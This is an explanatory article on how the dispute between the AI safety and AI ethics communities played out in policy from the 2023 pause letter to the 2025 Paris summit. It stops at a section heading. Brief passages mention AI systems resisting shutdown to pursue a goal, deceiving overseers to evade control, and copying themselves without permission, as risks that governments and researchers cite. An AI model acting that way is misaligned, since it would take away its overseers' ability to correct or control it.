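# How the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics shifted from 2023 to 2025

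## What did the two camps disagree about when the 2023 pause letter appeared?

AI ethics and AI safety are research and advocacy communities that study the harm AI can do and press companies and governments to prevent it. AI ethics focuses on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and concentrated corporate power, while AI safety focuses on severe harm from increasingly capable AI, including misuse and loss of human control. Both want to restrain developers, but they have long disagreed about which harms should take priority. The disagreement reached the newspapers in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit on the AI safety side, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Prominent AI ethics researchers whose work the letter cited rejected it. The dispute continued through government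 summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and into 2025, when governments turned to "security" and "innovation".

### The two communities

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces AI ethics to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the social study of how science and machines get made. The field's best-known venue is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT). Its organisations include the AI Now Institute and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. A typical problem is a program that scores job applicants or borrowers and treats one group worse than another. The usual remedies are audits, disclosure and enforcement of the law, and sometimes a refusal to deploy the system.

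AI safety researchers study how to make a powerful machine do what its makers intend, a question that control theorists raised in the mid-twentieth century. Many in the field now want above all to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A good number came to it through effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with available resources, or through longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the very large number of people who may live in the far future. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and computer scientist Stuart Russell's work are standard reading, and much of the argument takes place on web forums such as LessWrong. The typical problem is an AI system that pursues a goal its makers did not intend and resists being switched off because that would prevent it from reaching the goal. The remedies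 include technical work on "alignment" (matching a system's goals to human ones), tests for dangerous capabilities, and limits on the largest training runs.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the difference between the two camps mostly one of emphasis. He quotes Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety. Aaronson had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant the same thing, until he learned that the two communities "despise each other".

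Bristow and his co-authors think the picture of two camps is largely a caricature, which the vocabulary helps to sustain. Calling discrimination a "near-term" problem suggests that it will soon pass. Keeping the word "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it harms. People also disagree about whether recent models are a real step change, whether openly released models are dangerous, and how far anyone can steer the technology, and their view on one question need not determine their view on another. Bristow and colleagues do find some real differences. The main one is how likely people think uncontrollable AI is. AI safety researchers expect it to become possible if development continues, while AI ethics researchers consider the probability negligible for the foreseeable future. The camps also differ in their values. AI safety leans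 towards protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while AI ethics gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens.

Many people fit neither label. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut co-authored a 2022 paper on present-day AI as a contributor to existential risk, a subject that belongs to both fields. In 2023, a public statement by FAccT called on policymakers to use the tools that research on algorithmic harm had already produced. Its signatories included Gebru and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as Roman Yampolskiy, who has argued that people may be unable to monitor or manage highly advanced AI, and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The binary is therefore a poor description of individuals, though it was a better description of how people behaved towards one another.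 Bristow and colleagues supply some evidence of this behaviour themselves, having left out the names of everyone who had commented on their draft because the topic was so sensitive.

### The letter of 22 March and the reply of 31 March

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. It cited a race to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The institute also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of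 computing power, watermarks on synthetic media, a certification system, liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption.

The letter opens by asserting that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks, "as shown by extensive research". The first work cited in the supporting footnote is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which warned about large language models, programs that learn from vast quantities of text to produce more of it. According to the UW News summary, *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021), such models perpetuate racism and do significant environmental damage. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that research should move away from ever larger models.

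Gebru complained that the institute had cited the paper for the opposite of its point. According to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, she said that one of the biggest harms of language models comes from claiming that they have human-competitive intelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered in general terms in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that a citation meant only that the cited author endorsed that one sentence, not the rest of the letter. This does not address Gebru's complaint, since she objected to that very sentence.

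On 31 March the paper's four authors (Gebru, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell, who had led ethical AI research at Google) replied together. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes present harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the harms they listed: exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression and damages the information people rely on, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes a product look like an agent, when accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). They therefore wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability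 and exploitative labour practices. They also rejected the letter's premise that society must adapt to whatever the laboratories produce, because they saw the race as a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive" and thought people could decide otherwise.

The same day, the Future of Life Institute published *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers among the harms of existing AI. The institute said it had supported measures against these harms, such as the EU's AI Act, and called the two sets of problems "not mutually exclusive". The letter itself had covered much less. It raised propaganda and job losses but did not mention discrimination or the people whose labour and writing go into the models. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist quoted in *Computing*, argued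 that for each danger the institute had chosen a speculative version and ignored the one "already harming people".

The two texts agreed more on remedies than their tone suggests. The institute wrote that decisions about AI must not fall to "unelected tech leaders", and the four authors refused to adjust to the priorities of "a few privileged individuals". Both wanted outsiders to hold developers to account. The four authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations and said they had proposed them in 2021; Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them on watermarking as an example. They disagreed with the institute about what an overseer should examine. An inspector following the letter would start by measuring a training run, while one following the reply would start with the company's data and payroll. Mitchell objected that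 nobody could tell which systems counted as "more powerful than GPT-4", and the institute suggested the amount of computation used in training as a measure. Bender considered the size of the model irrelevant and argued that outsiders could understand these systems if companies disclosed their training data and design.

### The distraction argument

Behind the exchange lay a claim that AI ethics researchers had made before and would make often afterwards, the distraction argument. In full it has four steps:

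1. Attention, money and political will for dealing with AI are limited.
2. Talk of existential risk draws a large part of them.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.
4. AI companies benefit, and so have reason to encourage the talk.

Sarah Myers West argued in the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that a focus on hypothetical risks distracts from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Bristow and colleagues collect several arguments that this focus also benefits AI companies. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which helps with publicity, hiring and investors. Executives can call for regulation of future systems while the ones on sale escape it. Heavy rules can also shut out smaller competitors. The argument about companies looked stronger in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and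 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined more than 350 others in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi 2023).

The AI safety side has mostly argued that the amount of attention available is not fixed. Häggström, who places himself nearer to AI safety, imagines two neighbouring fields inside a larger one. If the larger field has a fixed pool of attention, whatever one gains the other loses. But alarm about one may enlarge the pool, and enough of the new attention may spill over to leave the other better off. Häggström cites two early attempts to find out which happens. Erich Grunewald found that indicators of attention and resources for AI ethics had risen after the letters of spring 2023. In an experiment, Daniel Friedrich found that people who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work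 on AI ethics problems. Neither finding settles the question. ChatGPT had just made every question about AI more prominent, so AI ethics could have grown in 2023 and still have received less than it would have without the talk of extinction.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the argument more formally in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. (Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute.) They list the effects that critics blame on talk of existential risk: hype and investment grow, executives dominate policy debates, companies steer discussion towards the future, and politicians legislate for it. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler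 explanation. Executives have dominated policy in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played down dangers. As for politicians, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they grant that some trade-offs are real. Cleaning a dataset of bias, for instance, may do nothing to prevent loss of control. They argue more convincingly against the step about companies. In one of their examples, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, also said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions, so a large AI company could find either message useful. The evidence on politicians is weaker, since one governor's choices show little about how ministries or foundations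 divide their time.

Häggström also asks whether AI existential risk is real. Meredith Whittaker, a leading AI ethics figure, has called it a "ghost story". If she is right, any money spent on it is wasted, whether or not AI ethics would otherwise have received it, but asking AI safety researchers to be quiet is reckless if the risk is real. Häggström also notes that demands for the other side to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics, and that AI safety researchers seldom object to work on bias as such. But Bristow and colleagues record the opposite grievance, that AI safety advocates had dismissed concerns about bias as "pet issues" and ignored the expertise of people who study it.

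### The objection to longtermism

The 31 March reply contained another complaint, which is easily confused with the distraction argument. The four authors described the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organisation, attached to a future of "radically enhanced posthumans" and space colonies. This is an objection to the other side's beliefs, so it would apply even if money and attention were unlimited. Conversely, someone with no opinion about longtermism can still hold that talk of extinction crowds out other work.

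Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres developed the objection in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym covers transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a family of futuristic, mostly techno-optimistic movements. Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can, is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They say that discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement and that its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols are possible. Torres had already applied the idea to the pause letter in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, saying that longtermists had promoted AGI as a saviour, billionaires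 and companies had believed them, and the longtermists were now alarmed at the speed of development.

Häggström grants that the heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement and then raced ahead, and that until about 2022 many in AI safety treated a slowdown as close to unmentionable. But he rejects the inference from this history that people who now ask for a pause will rejoin the race once they think alignment is solved, and so cannot be trusted. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton unfairly. Hinton had called replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias, but had added that bias is happening now and needs urgent attention. They left out the addition. In his most useful reply, Häggström concedes that he thinks AI safety can do without longtermism in public debate. If AI might kill everyone now alive within years,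 nobody needs a theory about trillions of future people to want to prevent it. Bristow and colleagues similarly separate the general idea of AI safety from particular versions of it, some of which may deserve the criticism. These replies refute the objection as an argument about whether the risk exists, but they do less to answer the worry about who would end up in charge of a technology that its founders regard as humanity's destiny.

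### An experiment on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the distraction argument so far. The two political scientists ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks from AI, another read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

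Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it, "likelihood" meant how likely the outcome was within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be if it happened. The table gives the average change in ratings after the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of comparisons.

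| Rating | Study and scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
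| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Most changes in their ratings of immediate harms were small increases. In the second study, however, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the distraction argument predicts, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance after correction. The larger third study did not replicate this drop. Its figures imply a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the change, which makes a drop of that size unlikely. In every group of the third study, people also thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones.

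Some on the AI safety side thought this settled the question. The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the summary published by the University of Zurich, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

Hoes and Gilardi's result supports only a narrow conclusion, because they measured public concern after a single set of headlines. They did not test how foundations spend money, what researchers choose to study or which problems governments take up, which were what Myers West and others had complained about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the result as evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaving the question open for institutions. Part of the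 reason is that a survey respondent can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, while a foundation with one grant to award, or a minister drawing up the agenda for the Bletchley summit, has to choose between them.

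## Which camp's concerns did governments take up between Bletchley and Seoul?

Between October 2023 and May 2024, the American and British governments took up both camps' concerns through an executive order, two summits and two new institutes. Most of what they asked of AI companies concerned dangerous capabilities in the largest models, which was the AI safety agenda. On discrimination, workers' rights and privacy, they mostly instructed government departments or left the matter to other international bodies.

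### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to the federal government. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. This one had been cancelled by the end of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the text of the order, opens with eight principles. Safety and security come first, followed by innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad.

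Section 4.2 contains the main duty for companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president secure what national defence needs, to have the Secretary of Commerce require reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are broadly capable models that could seriously threaten security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. Developers had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), how they protected those weights from theft, and the results of red-teaming (probing a system for flaws).

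Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. Such a cluster, running at full speed, would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

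In his executive order, Biden adopted the Future of Life Institute's ideas of tracking large pools of computing power and measuring models by their training computation, but not its pause. Nothing in Section 4.2 allowed the government to stop a training run, whatever the tests found. This part of the order also included little of the AI ethics researchers' agenda. The order's definition of red-teaming includes a search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", but the list of results that developers had to hand over before official testing guidance existed leaves out discrimination. It covers biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

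Discrimination appears at length elsewhere in the order, in provisions that mostly address officials:

| Section | Who had to act | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2, very large models | Developers and owners of large computing clusters | Report to the government on training, security and test results |
| 6, workers | Labor Department, Council of Economic Advisers | Study job losses; write best practices for employers |
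| 7, civil rights | Attorney General; departments of Labor, Housing, Health and Agriculture | Coordinate enforcement of existing law; report on AI in policing and sentencing; issue guidance on hiring, tenant screening and public benefits |
| 8, consumers, patients and students | Departments of Health, Transportation and Education | Set up task forces; write strategies; track clinical errors that AI causes, including through bias |
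| 9, privacy | White House budget office, federal standards institute | Review agencies' purchases of personal data; write guidelines on privacy technology |
| 10, government's own AI | Federal agencies | Follow minimum practices where AI affects people's rights or safety |

The order uses stronger language about reports from developers than about bias in mortgage lending. It says the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" the reports, while the heads of two financial regulators "are encouraged to consider using their authorities, as they deem appropriate" to make lenders check their models for bias. Those regulators are independent of the White House, and the order's definition of an agency excludes such bodies. Other provisions had deadlines and firm instructions, but companies could ignore the result. For example, the Labor Department had to publish best practices on workplace AI within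 180 days, but employers could decide whether to follow them.

Section 10 of the order went furthest on present harms. Biden told the budget office to specify minimum practices for agencies, including public consultation, checks for discriminatory effects, notice that AI is in use, and human review of adverse decisions. Several came from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published in 2022 as non-binding advice. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the draft rules covered uses in health, education, employment, benefits, policing and immigration. This was a substantial gain for AI ethics, since governments are often responsible for wrongly denied benefits and false facial recognition matches. But the rules did not cover national security systems, and they reached private companies only through what agencies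 bought. AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classifies the order as applying primarily to government.

The law available to Biden partly explains the imbalance. Discrimination in housing and credit was already illegal, whether a person or a program committed it, and much of Section 7 directs agencies to apply those statutes. No comparable law covered models that could help someone make a weapon, so any duty had to be new. The order's value to the AI ethics camp therefore depended heavily on whether officials enforced existing laws.

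### Why the Bletchley summit was narrow

The UK government held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defines AI safety as preventing and mitigating harm from AI, including psychological and economic harm to individuals. The organisers chose a much narrower agenda of two risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time): misuse, such as help with a biological attack, and loss of control.

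They argued that these risks were new and urgently needed international discussion, whereas bias, misinformation and job losses were already being addressed in national policy and in forums such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also records officials pointing to these existing talks. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reports that Matt Clifford, who helped plan the event, wanted a short guest list because the venue was small and he wanted a focused meeting.

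There was a reasonable case for dividing the work, since the Council of Europe, among other bodies, was negotiating the first intergovernmental treaty on AI, which dealt with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the division meant that national leaders and the largest developers met to discuss the safety camp's concerns and left the ethics camp's to other forums.

Critics also objected to the word "frontier". In July 2023, four AI companies had defined frontier models as models more capable than the best existing ones. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, calls "frontier" an "undefinable moving-target term" that exempts existing models from regulation. The UK's definition partly answered the objection, because it covered models that "match or exceed" the best existing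 ones. It still left out most of the simpler software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers.

On 30 October, the day Biden signed his order, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent an open letter to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated it with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and the AI Now Institute. They wrote that the summit had "marginalised" the communities and workers most affected by AI. They called it a closed-door event, "overly focused on speculation" about existential risks from systems built by companies that now wanted to shape the rules. Their examples of present harms included being "fired from your job by algorithm", unfair profiling of loan applicants, biometric surveillance and predictive policing.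 They argued that dealing with present risks would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

The guest list supports only part of the complaint. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees includes AI Now itself, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work on AI ethics, as well as AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety. It also includes about 40 companies and industry bodies, but no trade unions.

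### What the countries at Bletchley agreed

The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). One paragraph lists human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the issues to address, and describes them all as "critically important". The next warns of frontier AI's potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The agenda for cooperation covers only frontier AI and has two items: a shared scientific understanding of the risks and national policies to deal with them. On bias and privacy, the signatories welcomed work in other forums but made no specific commitments. AI safety advocates did not get all their language either, as the words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear.

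According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants wanted present harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, and noted that work on one did not exclude work on the other. But the practical results concerned frontier models. Several governments and developers agreed on state-led testing of the next generation of models before release, and the countries backed a scientific report on frontier AI led by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher. The more ambitious safety proposals were left for later meetings. These included making the companies' voluntary promises legally binding and treating models as dangerous until proven safe.

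US Vice President Kamala Harris argued for a wider view of AI risk at the American embassy in London on the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity and demanded global action. She then described an elderly man whose health plan drops him because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake images, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether each case was not "existential" for the person or the family. She proposed that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk".

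Harris was using "existential" loosely, since a wrongful imprisonment, however terrible, is not a risk to humanity's survival. But she was also disputing who could claim the word "safety", which Bristow and his co-authors had said was too often reserved for extinction risks. She applied it to both sets of harms. This had an advantage for AI ethics, because a government that had promised AI safety could then be held to that promise on bias. The disadvantage was that officials could also keep the promise by working only on weapons.

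### The two institutes

Harris also announced the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing advanced AI models, and the UK launched its own at the summit. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The White House asked it both to evaluate dangerous capabilities and to write guidance for regulators on watermarking, privacy and "harmful algorithmic discrimination". The UK government described a similar range for its institute, from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control.

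On paper, both institutes served both camps until the two governments renamed them in 2025, but their methods favoured AI safety. Testing a model before release can show whether it gives useful advice on making a pathogen. It is less able to show whether a landlord's screening software rejects black applicants, because that depends on the landlord's data and on what happens to people afterwards. Neither founding text gave the institute power to keep a model off the market, and the British one relied on companies to submit their models voluntarily.

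### Seoul: company promises and new vocabulary

The UK and South Korea co-hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. There, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would describe how the company measures its models' risks and set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" unless the company can reduce it. If safeguards could not keep a model below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

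This was a conditional version of the pause letter's demand, but each company would stop individually, at a point largely of its own choosing. Governments could advise on the thresholds "as appropriate". AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) calls the promises "voluntary commitments", and the announcement mentions no penalty for breaking them. Bengio welcomed them but said regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them.

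Between Bletchley and Seoul, governments became more specific about one of the AI safety camp's concerns, loss of control. At Bletchley they had spoken of it in general terms. Six months later, they gave examples. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes a statement by ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative, which said that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. It also gave the example of a model helping a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons. The ministers planned to work out thresholds for such severe risks before the French summit.

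The language around it had changed too. The leaders of ten countries and the EU declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "interrelated goals". South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol had proposed these three values in his opening remarks, according to MLex's *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme gives the subtitle of the leaders' session as "towards an Innovative and Inclusive Future". The host dropped "safety" from the event's name, and the French meeting was to be called the "AI Action Summit". In their statement, ministers promised to create an environment that favours AI-driven innovation and to support the adoption of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance. They also wrote of "safety and security" together.

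In 2023 the Bletchley signatories had already recognised the importance of "pro-innovation" regulation, but innovation was only a consideration then. By May 2024 it was one of three headings, so governments had begun to change their vocabulary well before 2025.

In the Seoul texts, "inclusivity", the heading that seems closest to AI ethics, mostly means access to AI: a fair share of the benefits, digital education, linguistic diversity and a larger role for developing countries. The texts do mention human rights, privacy and vulnerable groups, but none of the three contains the word "bias" or "discrimination". Wider access to AI does not protect workers from being dismissed by an algorithm.

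### Did safety displace ethics?

The American evidence mostly suggests that concern about extinction did not displace concern about present harms. Biden's executive order covered both agendas, and its reporting requirement for large models did not weaken the sections on civil rights and workers. Funding for work on present harms was also growing. Alongside Harris's speech, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, announced more than $200 million for AI work on democratic rights, workers, transparency and related aims. Some of this might have happened without any talk of extinction, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the distraction argument.

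The summits fit that argument better. Leaders have little time, and the British organisers openly devoted it to frontier risk and left bias to others. But nobody can know whether the same leaders would have come to a summit on discrimination, and the organisers' preference does not explain what happened at Seoul. If safety alone had been crowding out ethics, more talk of catastrophe should have replaced talk of bias. That happened to some extent in the passages on severe risks, but the larger addition at Seoul was innovation, which neither camp had asked for.

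Governments took up concerns from both camps. They addressed AI ethics mainly through instructions to American agencies, and AI safety through company promises and government testing. Little of this could bind developers. In Biden's order and the summit agreements, the only firm legal duty on makers of frontier models was to report to the government, which a company could do without changing its models.

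## What did each camp lose when governments turned to security and innovation in 2025?

Both camps lost influence with the American and British governments in the first seven months of 2025, and AI ethics lost more. Britain's AI Security Institute stopped working on bias, and the Trump administration began to treat much of the work against discrimination as a form of bias. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. AI safety also lost its only legal requirement for developers and its central place at the international summits. Governments still tested whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons, but officials now called this work security.

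### The repeal of Biden's order

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, ending the reporting duty on makers of frontier models after less than fifteen months. The order was one item in a long list of repeals, and his stated purpose had little to do with AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) begins with a complaint that "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), the American name for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination, had corrupted the country's institutions.

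Three days later Trump signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) sets out a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed that policy, and gave the advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. Those memoranda contained most of what AI ethics had gained from Biden.

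The statutes against discrimination in housing and credit stayed in force, but agencies no longer had a presidential instruction to apply them to AI. Trump also called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He used "bias" to mean political slant, whereas AI ethics researchers had used it to mean unequal treatment, and his officials would soon describe attempts to correct unequal treatment as politically slanted.

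### The Paris summit

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. Ministers at the earlier Seoul summit had planned to work out thresholds for severe risks by then. The Paris summit instead produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed it, as did the EU and the African Union Commission.

Accounts differ on whether the statement addresses safety. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* lists "safe" among the statement's aims, while Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained to Euronews (2025) that it did not address security threats. The text supports both. In the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories want AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for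 "progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". But they set no thresholds and mention neither weapons nor loss of control. The one risk they specifically promise to keep addressing is the risk to "information integrity", which mainly means misinformation. Knott points out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that they do not refer to the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at Bletchley had commissioned.

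AI ethics did better than AI safety in the text. The signatories backed a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, welcomed another on its energy use, and wanted to avoid "market concentration". They listed human rights, gender equality and consumer protection as matters for "global reflection". But they created no rules, and the words "bias" and "discrimination" are missing from the text, as they had been at Seoul.

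Some ethicists welcomed the change of subject. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, were pleased to see a move away from talk of existential threats, although they thought the summit a failure overall. MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris*, saw an opportunity to marginalise existential risk for good. The Ada Lovelace Institute regretted that the agenda lacked the "safety commitments of previous summits", according to UKTN's *Paris AI summit declaration 'not strong enough' says Lovelace Institute* (2025). The safety camp was furious. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that when a draft leaked, Stuart Russell called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

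The United States did not sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he also said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. Critics of the safety camp had raised the same suspicion in 2023 to argue for regulating the products these companies already sold, but Vance used it to argue for less regulation altogether. He also dismissed diversity efforts, citing image generators that had depicted George Washington as black.

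Vance did address one present harm, the harm to workers. He promised American workers "a seat at the table" and said that AI would raise their wages and never replace human beings. Tasioulas and his co-authors replied that a policy for workers would need antitrust enforcement, strong labour protections and unions able to influence how employers use AI, none of which Vance had offered.

The British refusal was harder to interpret. The government said it agreed with much of the declaration, and it had signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the government's two objections, that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Tegmark had made much the same complaint about security.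 But a British trade body for AI businesses welcomed the decision as a chance to work closely with American partners, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was difficult to see what in the statement the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The security objection was at least consistent with what ministers did three days after the refusal.

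### The British institute drops bias

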